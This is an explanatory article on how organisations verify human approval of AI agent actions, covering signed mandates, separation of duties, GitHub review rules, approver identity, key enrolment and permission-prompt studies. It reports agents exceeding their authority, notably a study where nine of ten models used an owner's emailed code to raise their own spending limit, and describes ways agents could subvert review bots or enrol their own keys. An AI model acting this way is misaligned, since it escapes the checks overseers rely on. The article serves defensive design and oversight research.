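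Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent joins the buyer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to an article reposted by the FIDO Alliance. Before the agent can complete a purchase, the buyer confirms with a biometric check that they intend to pay. The merchant, the card issuer and the service that settles disputes each receive only the part of the data they need. The framework works with AP2. Because the record keeps the instructions with the transaction, someone handling a complaint can compare what the buyer asked for with what the agent bought.

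*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a similar record for agents in general. Before the agent starts, the user signs the boundaries of its task, a time window, a digest of the operator's instructions to the agent and a commitment to the state of the model. The signed record goes into a log that allows only additions. If the operator later changed the instructions, they would no longer match the signed digest. Like Schrock's text, this is a draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard.

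In all these designs, a person no longer reviews each exact action. Ben's signature on the overnight limits is evidence that he accepted up to five column deletions in two tables, but not that he considered any particular column. An agent under an attacker's control could use the whole allowance, so Ben has to judge the limits by the worst set of actions they permit rather than by what he expects the agent to do. If one of the import tables holds the only copy of last year's invoices, a limit of five deletions doesn't protect them. A trusted display can list the limits accurately, but it can't show him the actions because the agent hasn't chosen them yet.

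Signed limits can also fail to express what the person wanted. A mandate for running shoes under 120 euros permits a pair in the wrong size if the buyer forgot to specify the size. Kodathala and colleagues cite a separate security analysis of AP2, which argues that valid signatures on mandates do not guarantee that a purchase reflects the user's intent. A buyer who is present can notice the wrong size on the screen, but if they are absent, nobody notices until the parcel arrives, and the merchant can point to a valid mandate.

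Designers can require the person's fresh approval for riskier actions. In Agent Step-Up, the server, not the agent, writes the limits of an advance approval. Separately, by default, if within ten minutes a user's agents spend $200 or take five actions other than reading, the next action needs a fresh approval, even if an advance approval covers it. If this happens at night, the agent stops and waits for Ben.

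The audit record should distinguish between the two kinds of approval. For an overnight deletion, the auditor needs the limits Ben signed and the executor's entry for each column the agent dropped, including the number of uses remaining. She can then confirm that the third deletion was within the limits, but she should not record that Ben approved that column by name.

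## Who may approve, and how self-review is barred

A valid signature doesn't show that the signer was entitled to approve, so a company needs separate rules to keep Ana from approving her own agent's deletion. These rules rest on separation of duties, the principle that nobody may complete a sensitive step alone. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described a version for computers called separation of privilege, which they traced to an observation by R. Needham. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock (reprinted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*).

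In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson took the principle from business practice. They divided a transaction into steps and gave each step to a different person. In a purchase, for example, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises the payment. An employee who wants to pay an invented supplier then needs accomplices.

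A self-review ban follows Clark and Wilson because it requires one person to propose an action and another to decide on it. A quorum rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder because it sets how many people must approve the same request. A company can adopt either rule alone, but a quorum of two without a self-review ban lets the requester supply one of the two approvals.

### Counting approvals

In software, both controls come down to a count:

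```
counted = the different people who
            are on the policy's list of approvers,
            did not initiate the action, and
            approved exactly the content about to take effect

allow only if counted >= the required number
```

Schrock's format for signed approvals shows how these rules apply when several people must approve. Suppose the policy for production deletions requires signatures from two of three approvers, Ben, Carla and Dev. The system prepares a separate context for each of them to sign, and every context contains the same action digest. If Ben and Carla sign, the quorum is complete, and Dev's unsigned context doesn't invalidate the approval. Schrock requires developers to test this case, because faulty software could silently require all three signatures. The verifier rejects the whole set if Ben signs twice or if the initiator signs. It also rejects the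 set if the list of approvers came from whoever presented the signatures instead of from the policy, because the agent's software could then pick the two people least likely to object.

All the signatures must also come from the same attempt. The party relying on the approval therefore issues a random number, which every approver's context includes. Without it, someone could combine Ben's signature on an abandoned Monday request with Carla's on a new Thursday request. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes a related gap, through which a change could reach a protected branch (a version of the code with rules on who may alter it) without an approved pull request. GitHub has since stopped combining approvals from separate pull requests.

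These comparisons use account names, so if Ben has a second account called "ben-admin", a simple program counts him as two people. Schrock's required tests include one for a duplicate human, but software can detect the duplicate only if the company's directory records that both accounts belong to Ben.

The last condition in the count, that the approved content is the content about to take effect, needs special care with pull requests, because the author can add code while reviewers are reading. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, warns that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that dismisses an approval if the set of changes later differs from the one GitHub recorded at approval. Merging a related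 pull request can also cause a difference, even if the author adds nothing.

If every new addition cancels earlier approvals, even a small correction to a large change means that all its reviewers must review it again. As a compromise, GitHub can keep earlier approvals as long as someone other than the person who made the latest addition approves it. Suppose Ben approves the migration script, the agent adds a line, and Carla approves the new version. Ben's approval still counts, although he has never seen the line. GitHub recommends dismissing old approvals if a team fears that someone will slip unapproved content into an approved pull request.

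Microsoft and Amazon build similar rules into their cloud services. Microsoft Entra, which companies use to manage staff accounts, can require approval before an employee switches on an administrator role for a limited time. Approvers cannot approve their own requests, and Entra does not accept approvals from service principals, the accounts that programs use. In AWS's multi-party approval, an administrator forms a team and sets how many members must approve a protected operation, such as regaining access to an isolated backup vault. Changes to the team also need the team's approval, so an administrator can't first fill it with people who will agree.

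A larger quorum gives little protection if the same false description misleads everyone in it. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists "approval workflows with quorum logic" as its measure against agents that exploit human trust. If Ben and Carla both rely on the agent's sentence about a leftover column, they will probably make the same mistake.

### When the person who instructed the agent wants to approve

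To compare the approver with the initiator, a system has to identify the initiator, and an agent makes that ambiguous. Ana asked for a tidy database, but the agent chose the column, wrote the migration script and opened the pull request. If the system records only the agent as the author, Ana appears to be an independent reviewer.

That view has some merit. Ana did not write the script, so she may notice a mistake in it as a colleague would. But she set the goal, and she may share the agent's assumption that nobody uses the column. Her review also gives no protection if she wants to sabotage the table, because she could tell the agent to write the harmful change and then approve it as its reviewer. Separation of duties is supposed to guard against both error and fraud, and Ana's approval can help only with error.

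Comparing names literally does not stop people from approving requests made by their own agents. In Schrock's format the initiator is typically the agent, so the check excludes "agent-of-ana" but allows "ana". The draft lets software record the delegation under which the agent acted, and the approver's signature then covers that entry, but the verifier must treat the entry as a claim and not accept it as proof. It is safer for the policy to leave the person who instructed the agent off the list of eligible approvers for that request, so the company needs a reliable record of who that person is.

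GitHub records who asked its coding agent for a pull request and uses that record to bar self-review. Its general rule, in *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, is that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. When the agent is the author, the approval of the person who asked for the work doesn't count toward the required number, and another reviewer has to approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The agent itself cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review.

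The same rule applies to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve them. Work that nobody requested by hand therefore still has an initiator, but it may be the wrong person. Suppose Ana created an automation that responds to new bug reports, and Dev files a report that tells the agent to drop the column. The rule bars Ana, who may not know about the request, from approving the pull request. As GitHub states the rule, Dev can approve it, despite having written the instruction the agent followed.

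Similarly, if Ben asks the agent to correct the script during a review, GitHub names him as co-author of the agent's new commit. But the ban covers the person who asked for the pull request, and Ben asked only for a change to it. A strict company would treat him as a contributor from then on and bring in Carla to review.

GitHub can apply its ban because the request to the agent passes through GitHub. If Ana runs another vendor's agent on her laptop and it uses her account, she is the author, and the ordinary ban excludes her. If the agent has its own account, the pull request may contain nothing that connects it to Ana. A company that allows this would have to record the connection itself, for example by registering a responsible person for each agent account and barring that person from approving the agent's pull requests. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity that receives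 authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability. An agent with its own account fits this definition, but the company still needs a human to answer for what the agent did.

GitHub's rule is looser for deployments. According to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), a required reviewer used to be able to approve a deployment they had started. Since October 2023, administrators can forbid this, but the ban is off by default. They can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, each with at least read access to the code. A single approval is enough, so the built-in rule cannot require a quorum.

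The deployment ban also applies to whoever started the run, who may not be the person who requested the change. If Ben merges the agent's pull request and the merge starts the deployment, Ben cannot approve the deployment. Ana, who asked the agent to write the script, can approve the deployment if she is on the list. She can therefore both request a change and approve its deployment, because each gate compares its approver only with its own initiator.

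### Two approvals from Ana, a bot and Ben

GitHub's review bot, Copilot code review, can now also give approvals that count toward the required number, in a preview released on 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this is off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or for single repositories, and limit it to certain file paths. Ana's company could let the bot approve changes to documentation but not to migration scripts. New commits cancel the bot's approval, as they would a human reviewer's.

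Suppose Ana assigns the tidying to GitHub's coding agent, which opens a pull request with the migration script. The repository requires two approvals, and Ana, the review bot and Ben all try to approve. An independent human here is someone who neither asked for the change nor contributed to it. The count below assumes that the bot's approval is as valid on the coding agent's pull requests as on anyone else's.

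| Rule | Ana | Review bot | Ben | Approvals counted | Fewest independent humans who could complete the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any account except the one that opened the pull request | Counts | Counts | Counts | 3 | 0 |
| GitHub with bot approvals on | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts | 2 | 1 |
| GitHub with bot approvals off | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts | 1 | 2 |

Under the first rule, approvals from Ana and the bot are enough, so the script can delete the column before Ben opens the request. The second rule requires Ben's approval, but he is the only independent reviewer. The third requires approval from both Ben and another colleague, such as Carla. The phrase "two approvals required" in a company's policy can therefore mean zero, one or two independent reviewers.

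If the repository required only one approval and bot approvals were turned on, the bot alone could satisfy the rule. GitHub still requires a human to review and merge the coding agent's work, but that human could be Ana, because the ban stops her from approving the work but not from merging it.

The bot is also less independent than its separate account suggests. According to GitHub, it takes its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Whoever writes a change can therefore alter the bot's instructions in the same pull request. An agent could add an instruction to concentrate on readability, and a reviewer who looks only at the bot's verdict wouldn't notice.

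By default, the coding agent also asks Copilot code review to check its work before it finishes, and tries to fix whatever the review finds. A later approval from the same bot is therefore mainly evidence that the agent has dealt with the faults this bot can detect, and is weak evidence that there are no others.

A team can use the bot's review without counting it as an approval. GitHub handles automated results separately, through required status checks, which a pull request must pass before anyone can merge it. A team could build its own automated review as a required status check and reserve approvals for people. The team should name the program whose result it will accept, because otherwise anyone with write access can set the status.

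SLSA, a standard for software supply chain security, requires at the highest of its four *Source* levels that two "trusted persons" agree to every change in a protected branch. A trusted person must be a human whom the organisation has authorized to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version of the change for a particular branch, so approved code needs a new review if someone moves it to another branch.

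Ana and Ben can meet this standard together. If Ana uploads code that her agent wrote, she is the uploader and Ben is the reviewer. If the agent uploads it, Ana and Ben can be the two reviewers. SLSA accepts Ana as one of the two people, while GitHub discards her approval. The difference is partly in how they count: GitHub counts approvals on top of the request, while SLSA counts everyone who agreed, including the uploader. With one required approval and the bot's approvals turned off, GitHub would also let the change through after Ben's review, but it would not require Ana to read the code, whereas SLSA requires her to agree to the final version.

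SLSA lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software components, to merge changes without two-party review if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. Ana can change what a coding agent does with one sentence in a prompt, so extending the exception to the agent would defeat its purpose, even though the agent might technically qualify because she can't rewrite its code.

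### Authority, competence and responsibility

Ben's independence would be of little use if he didn't understand databases or if others could overrule his refusal. Technical systems capture expertise and authority only roughly. GitHub can require approval from a code owner, a person or team assigned to particular files, and Schrock's directory of approvers' keys has a field for their roles. Both record an assignment that someone in the company made, perhaps years ago.

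Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company can't avoid this provision by having an employee click through the results. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data-protection authorities, explained in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that human oversight has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who can only forward a refusal, or who sees only a score, doesn't meet this standard.

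Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also let overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

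The Act also has a quorum rule for systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who only sees that a colleague has agreed adds little.

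These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Neither Article 14 nor the data-protection guidance would normally govern the deletion of a database column, but a company can still use their criteria. Before it puts Ben on the list, it can ask whether he can refuse without anyone overruling him and whether he knows which programs read the table.

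Each contribution to the Linux kernel ends with a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

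Under the kernel's rule, Ana would submit her agent's work and be responsible for it, and her sign-off would not replace the maintainers' review. The sign-off is a line of plain text with no cryptographic signature, so an agent could type her name. It matters because she can be held to what she has declared.

### Small teams, emergencies, exemptions and habit

A company with one engineer can't separate duties. If its repository requires an approval, GitHub won't accept that engineer's approval of her own agent's pull request. She can drop the requirement or use her administrator rights to merge anyway. Approving from a second account would create a record of two people where there was only one. A record that labels the approval as self-review is more useful to an auditor. For rare and irreversible actions, she could pay an outside contractor to act as the second person. She can also meet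 SLSA's third level, which requires the organisation to continuously enforce whatever technical controls it has declared but doesn't require a second reviewer.

If a team of two bans self-review and sets a quorum of two, nothing can be approved. The team can require at most one approval, from the other person, and work then stops whenever that person is on holiday.

In an emergency, people may feel pressure to skip the second person. If a faulty release is losing orders at night, Ana should be able to restore yesterday's version without waiting for Ben to wake up. GitHub lets people who can bypass a deployment's rules force the waiting jobs ahead, with a field for a comment and a button to confirm that they understand the consequences. A company can use that comment to trigger a review by a second person the next morning. This is reasonable for actions that the company can reverse, but it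 is too late for a dropped column, and dropping a column can almost always wait.

Administrators' exemptions are harder to defend because they are often defaults that nobody chose. GitHub's branch protection rules don't apply to people with administrator permissions unless an organisation changes a setting to include them. If an administrator lends her credentials to an agent, the agent may inherit the exemption and be able to merge code without the two approvals that the company's engineers need.

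A reviewer's refusal can also be overridden. On GitHub, a reviewer can block a pull request by requesting changes, but if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. Ana could therefore dismiss Ben's objection while he is on holiday. A company that relies on Ben's veto should use GitHub's setting that limits who can dismiss reviews to named people or teams.

Even if the rules cover administrators, someone has the power to switch them off. SLSA deals with this by tracking the continuity of each control from a particular version of the code. If an administrator disables a control for five minutes and merges something, its continuity restarts from a later version. This does not prevent the merge, but an outsider who checks the history can find the interruption. SLSA recommends a mechanism that requires an administrator and at least one other trusted person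 to remove content from that history.

Two colleagues who approve each other's work by habit can satisfy all of these rules. Clark and Wilson recognised that separation of duties fails if employees collude, and habit can have the same effect without any agreement. Ben approves the changes from Ana's agent within a minute because she does the same for his. If the policy chooses the approver, Ana can't always send her requests to Ben. A system can also pick the approver at random from everyone qualified, provided there are enough qualified people. An auditor can search the records for pairs who approve each other's requests and never refuse, although they may be the only two people in the company who understand the billing system.

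## Checking that the approver is who the record says

A rule that bars Ana and allows Ben compares names, so it works only if the name "ben" in the record stands for Ben. The auditor needs to establish three things: that the company gave the account "ben" to the right man, that the public key on file for that account belongs to a device he holds, and that he himself used the device to give this approval at 14:32.

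Any one of the three links can fail while the other two hold, and the signature will still verify. An impostor who talks the help desk into opening an account breaks the first link. An administrator who registers their own key under Ben's name breaks the second, and a colleague who knows the PIN to Ben's phone breaks the third.

### From the person to the account

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, cover people who use government systems online, including employees and contractors. Private companies can use them as a benchmark. They distinguish identity proofing, which is establishing who someone is, from authentication, which NIST describes as establishing that the person logging in is a subscriber who has authenticated before. If the company opened the account "ben" for an impostor, even the strongest login shows only that the same impostor is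 logging in again.

An employer usually checks identity when it hires someone, but the link between an account and a person can weaken later. If four engineers share an account called "dba-oncall", any of them could have given an approval recorded under that name. If Ben leaves and a new employee called Ben gets the old account name, the auditor may blame the wrong man for the deletion. Schrock's draft leaves maintaining this link to whoever maintains the list of approvers.

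### From the account to the key

Enrolment is the step in which a company registers an approver's public key. In Schrock's format, the key goes into an approver directory. Each entry contains the approver's identifier, the public key, the type of key, the dates between which it is valid, and the approver's roles. Software combines the entries into a Merkle tree, a structure of digests that ends in a single digest called the head. With four approvers, in simplified form:

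- left = SHA-256(digest of Ben's entry, digest of Carla's entry)
- right = SHA-256(digest of Dev's entry, digest of Eva's entry)
- head = SHA-256(left, right)

Whoever is responsible for the directory signs the head. The record of Ben's approval includes his entry, the digest of Carla's entry and the value "right". The auditor can recompute the head from these and check its signature without access to the directory. With a thousand approvers, she would need about ten digests.

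The calculation shows that Ben's entry is in the signed directory, but not that the key in it is his. If only the operator signs the head, it can still enter its own key under "ben", and every signature will verify. Schrock calls this "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it".

His draft therefore proposes that the organisation that employs the approvers sign the directory with its own key, preferably one stored in hardware. If the operator runs the directory for the organisation, every new entry needs a second signature from either one of the organisation's administrators or a quorum of approvers already enrolled. That signature accompanies the approval record, so an outsider can check it.

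These measures separate the operator from the customer, which helps if the operator is an outside vendor. If Ben's employer runs the approval server itself, it is both operator and customer, and a quorum of colleagues is the better protection because the employer would need their help to enrol a false key. But Carla's signature on Ben's entry gives little assurance unless she checked with him, for instance by sitting beside him while he enrolled. The first approvers also have no enrolled colleagues to vouch for them. Schrock advises auditors to check who holds the directory key, and acknowledges that his formal models do not yet cover the directory.

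Enrolment must also be secure against an agent on the approver's computer. With the push-approval app Duo Mobile, according to Breckenridge and colleagues, the computer displays an activation code, and an agent that reads the code can use it to enrol its own key. Hardware attestation would prevent this, but it doesn't show whose device is being enrolled, so a colleague logged in as Ben could enrol their own genuine phone.

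A company could also enrol the device from a session that began before the agent gained control of the computer, as Breckenridge and colleagues suggest. Later changes need the same care as first enrolment. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* treats changing the phone number that receives login codes as registering a new means of login, since anyone who can change the number can receive the codes.

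### Replaced and cancelled keys

Rotation replaces a key, for instance when Ben gets a new phone, and his earlier approvals remain valid. Revocation cancels a key because someone may have misused it, which makes it harder to decide whether approvals signed before the revocation are still valid.

Suppose Ben's phone disappears at 9:00 with its PIN on a note in the case. A thief approves a deletion at 11:00, and Ben reports the loss at 17:00. The record of the 11:00 approval contains directory evidence from before the report, when the key was still valid. Anyone who checks that record offline, even ten years later, will see a valid approval, because the file doesn't change when the company cancels the key. Schrock therefore forbids software makers from describing an offline check as showing that an approval is "currently valid".

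Before deleting anything, the executor must check the current directory to confirm that the key is valid now, but the auditor needs to know whether the right person held the key at 11:00. If the company enters 17:00 as the key's end time, the thief's approval counts as valid even under the updated directory. The company should also record when the phone went missing and review every approval signed between then and when the loss was reported.

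An online check depends on the honesty of whoever answers. A dishonest operator of the log that stores the approval records could show one version to the executor and another to the auditor. Schrock proposes that independent witnesses sign the state of the log after checking that it extends the state they accepted before. Several servers run by the same company don't count as independent. Even honest witnesses can show only that two versions conflict, not that an auditor has received the latest one.

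### From the key to this approval

When a server signs the approval, the third link usually depends on a login that may be hours old. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sorts logins into three levels by how confident a service can be that the person controls the password or device registered for the account.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Basic | High | Very high |
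| Evidence | One factor is enough | Two factors | Two factors, including a key that can't leave its device |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest idle time | No limit required | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |
| Protection against fake login pages | Not required | Must be available | Required |
| Deliberate act at login, such as a touch | Not required | Recommended | Required |

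Synced passkeys can't reach level 3, because syncing requires the private key to leave the device. At levels 2 and 3, a face or fingerprint must be used with a physical device. An account at any level may be pseudonymous, so a high level doesn't make up for weak identity proofing.

The authentication levels grade logins, but an approval can come long after the login. Ben might log in at level 3 at 8:00, and a program that takes over his session could click "approve" at 14:32 without another check. A policy that requires only "level 3 authentication" would allow this, so it should also specify how recent the login must be.

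#### A fresh login on demand

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way for a server to require a newer or stronger login. It extends OAuth, a widely used system in which programs present access tokens to online services. When Ben clicks "approve", the approval page sends his decision with a token that gives the time of his last login. If the server requires a login within the past 60 seconds and Ben's is older, it rejects the request and returns that limit. The response can also specify a login method. The page then sends Ben to the company's login service, he logs in again, and the page repeats the request with a new token.

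Programs often renew tokens in the background, but renewal doesn't change the recorded login time, so an 8:00 login can't be mistaken for a new one. If Ben can't log in by the requested method, the login service should report an error instead of issuing a weaker token, which the server would reject again. The standard doesn't specify which actions require a fresh login, so each service has to decide.

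A fresh login is good evidence that Ben was present at about 14:31. It isn't tied to the content of the action, so malicious software in his browser could use the new token to approve something else. Schrock points out that it also doesn't leave a lasting record of the approval that an outsider could check.

#### A request sent to Ben's phone

A system can also contact Ben on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), a standard known as CIBA, describes how. The approval system sends a request directly to the login service, identifying Ben by one hint, such as his email address or account number. The login service contacts his phone, where he authenticates and consents, and then returns the result to the approval system. Ben doesn't need an open session on his computer, so he can respond if he is away from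 his desk when an agent needs approval.

CIBA has two optional protections against unwanted or confusing requests. The service can require a secret code that only Ben knows before it sends anything to his phone, which stops strangers from flooding him with prompts. It can also display a short message on both devices so that he can check that the messages match. This works well in one of the standard's examples, where a customer pays at a shop terminal and approves on a phone. It works less well for Ben because the request started with Ana's agent, whose screen he can't see, so his phone has to show him the action itself.

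NIST no longer accepts push logins in which a person compares two codes and then taps "approve", because people may approve without comparing. Attackers exploit this by sending request after request until someone taps to make them stop. Under NIST's rules, the person must carry the code from one device to the other within ten minutes, for instance by typing it, and each code works only once. A CIBA system that relied on the matching message and a tap would have the weakness NIST describes.

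The push also has to reach a phone that really is Ben's. *CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026), an individual draft and not a standard, proposes connecting CIBA to a companion specification for registering, attesting and retiring such phones.

#### A passkey for each approval

If Ben signs with a passkey, the identity check is part of the approval, so the age of his session doesn't matter.

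The approver can still give someone else the phone and its PIN. Breckenridge and colleagues note that only a biometric check at every approval would prevent one person from using another's enrolled device. Even that check depends on whose fingerprints the phone accepts, which the company normally can't see.

People often lend a device for an innocent reason, such as a holiday. Schrock's draft offers a better way, in which Ben signs a delegation to Carla and the approval record includes it. Carla can then approve only what the delegation covers and what Ben could have approved at that moment. The draft recommends at most two delegations in a row, each with its own signature. Schrock's reference software doesn't check delegations yet. If it did, the auditor would see that Carla made the decision, which a borrowed phone would hide.

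### Approvals by chat and email

Many teams approve by replying "yes, go ahead" in a chat or an email thread. The reply shows which account sent it. If an agent can send messages from that account, as many AI personal assistants can, the reply doesn't establish who approved, because the agent could have written it and the chat log would look the same.

A code sent by email has the same flaw if the agent can read the inbox. Breckenridge and colleagues gave agents built on ten models access to a user's email and a payment wallet with a spending limit, and asked them to pay invoices. Raising the limit required a code that the wallet company, Circle, emailed to the owner. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to raise the limit, but nine of the ten models used the emailed code to raise it in at least one of 20 runs. The tenth paid what the limit allowed and reported the rest.

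Circle now warns users not to give an agent unrestricted access to that inbox. The researchers consider this warning sensible but fragile, because an agent may still reach the inbox through a stored password or an already logged-in browser. NIST bars services from sending login codes by email, though they may still use email to confirm an address or send a recovery code.

Companies can still use chat to notify approvers of waiting requests. Ben can get a message with a link to the approval page, where he signs with a device the agent can't use. The chat account then doesn't need permission to approve anything.

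### Proof that a human acted, and proof that Ben did

Some systems try to prove only that a human is involved. The best known is World ID, a proof-of-personhood system that certifies each user as a unique human. A device called an Orb scans the user's iris, and the user receives a credential. The user's app can later produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user holds a valid credential without revealing who they are.

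An anonymous proof of personhood suits a website that wants to allow one account per human. It can't show that Ben approved the deletion, because any other credential holder could produce an equally valid proof. The company could register Ben's credential under his name, but it would then need a directory and careful enrolment, as with any other key, and Ben would no longer be anonymous to the company.

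Breckenridge and colleagues also found that a World ID proof is weak evidence that a human made the decision. They relied on World's documentation, code and simulator because the app's own code is not public. A user can add several apps or devices to one account, including one that an agent controls, and a service can't tell which of them produced a proof unless it also checks an optional attestation. The published version of World's own software for human approval has further faults. It shows the user a summary written by the agent and doesn't check that the returned proof belongs to the requested action. A draft World specification would let the phone's hardware sign a statement on whether it ran a biometric check. The researchers say that with that statement and the attestation, the app could meet their strongest standard for actions registered in advance.

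World does not aim to prevent delegation. Its AgentKit product links agents' wallets to verified humans, so a service can see that a person is behind an agent. The link does not show whether that person approved a particular step.

World ID and named approvals carry different privacy risks. World ID reveals little to the service that receives a proof, but the user has to provide an iris scan or, in 17 countries as of October 2026, an identity document. World ID also depends on a single global registry to detect people who enrol twice. A named approval needs no new biometric database if the fingerprint check stays on Ben's phone. But it gives his employer a lasting record of what he decided and when, and signed records are easy to pass on to customers, insurers or courts.

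A company can reduce that exposure by putting a random identifier in the record and keeping the matching name in a separate file for auditors. It should be more cautious about collecting approvers' face or fingerprint data on its own server. Doing so could make it harder for approvers to lend their devices, but a leak would expose data that they can't change the way they can change a password. Location checks also raise privacy concerns. NIST allows services to ask for more evidence when a login comes from an unexpected place, but requires them to include such signals in a privacy risk assessment. The signals don't raise the assurance level.

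### Attention, understanding and pressure

Even if all three links hold, the auditor knows only that Ben used his key to approve this action. She cannot tell whether he paid attention, understood the action, or was free to refuse. Schrock concedes that separation of duties does not protect against a coerced approver. Requiring Carla's approval as well makes coercion harder, unless the same manager can threaten both of them.

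Stronger identity evidence can even work against an approver who acted under pressure. If Ben's manager stood behind him and told him to sign, the record shows Ben's decision but omits the manager's role, and Ben can't blame an agent or an administrator for the approval.

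## Do people catch dangerous actions at permission prompts?

Ben's signature doesn't show whether he read the request, so a company that relies on human approval needs to know how often approvers refuse a bad action. Researchers have measured this mainly at permission prompts. In the largest experiment, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

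Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that experiment. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic recorded whether each tester approved it and compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, a setting in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action.

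The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, human approval added very little as a second line of defence behind such a check. Testers refused 6 (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the check let through. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

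The 5.2% is a rough figure because it rests on only six cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Still, testers did better on the commands that the check blocked, refusing 137 of 937 (14.6%). The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Even if the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have refused only about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, for a combined rate of 90.5%.

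These sums could be wrong if people would decide differently with the check in place. Someone who sees only the few requests that a program can't settle might read them more carefully, or might assume the program has already checked them well enough.

The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate stayed flat. Repetition is a likely cause of the decline, but it's unclear from the article whether Anthropic placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

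### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures. The article announces that auto mode will become the default on several paid plans from 14 August 2026, and the experiment is part of the company's case for the change. The article describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands, which matters because a useless program that blocked everything would score 100% on this measure.

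The testers weren't working on their own code either. A developer has a reason to reject a command that would erase her own project, while a tester in a disposable environment may assume that nothing there matters. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual. The experiment doesn't show which effect was stronger.

This weakness is common. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) observe that controlled studies of human oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, which has left research disconnected from practice.

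In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds the main conclusion convincing. He writes that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant requests for approval won't make people behave safely. He also notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He is more doubtful about Anthropic's separate claims on prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation of them.

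Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The deletion that Ana's agent proposes would qualify. The experiment provides little evidence about this kind of request, because Ben owns the service that uses the table and receives the request on its own, not as one of fifty prompts in the middle of another task.

### Two experiments with more frequent bad requests

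Independent researchers have found higher catch rates in smaller experiments. In one, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. Of the 113 people in the analysis, 34 had to allow or deny every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

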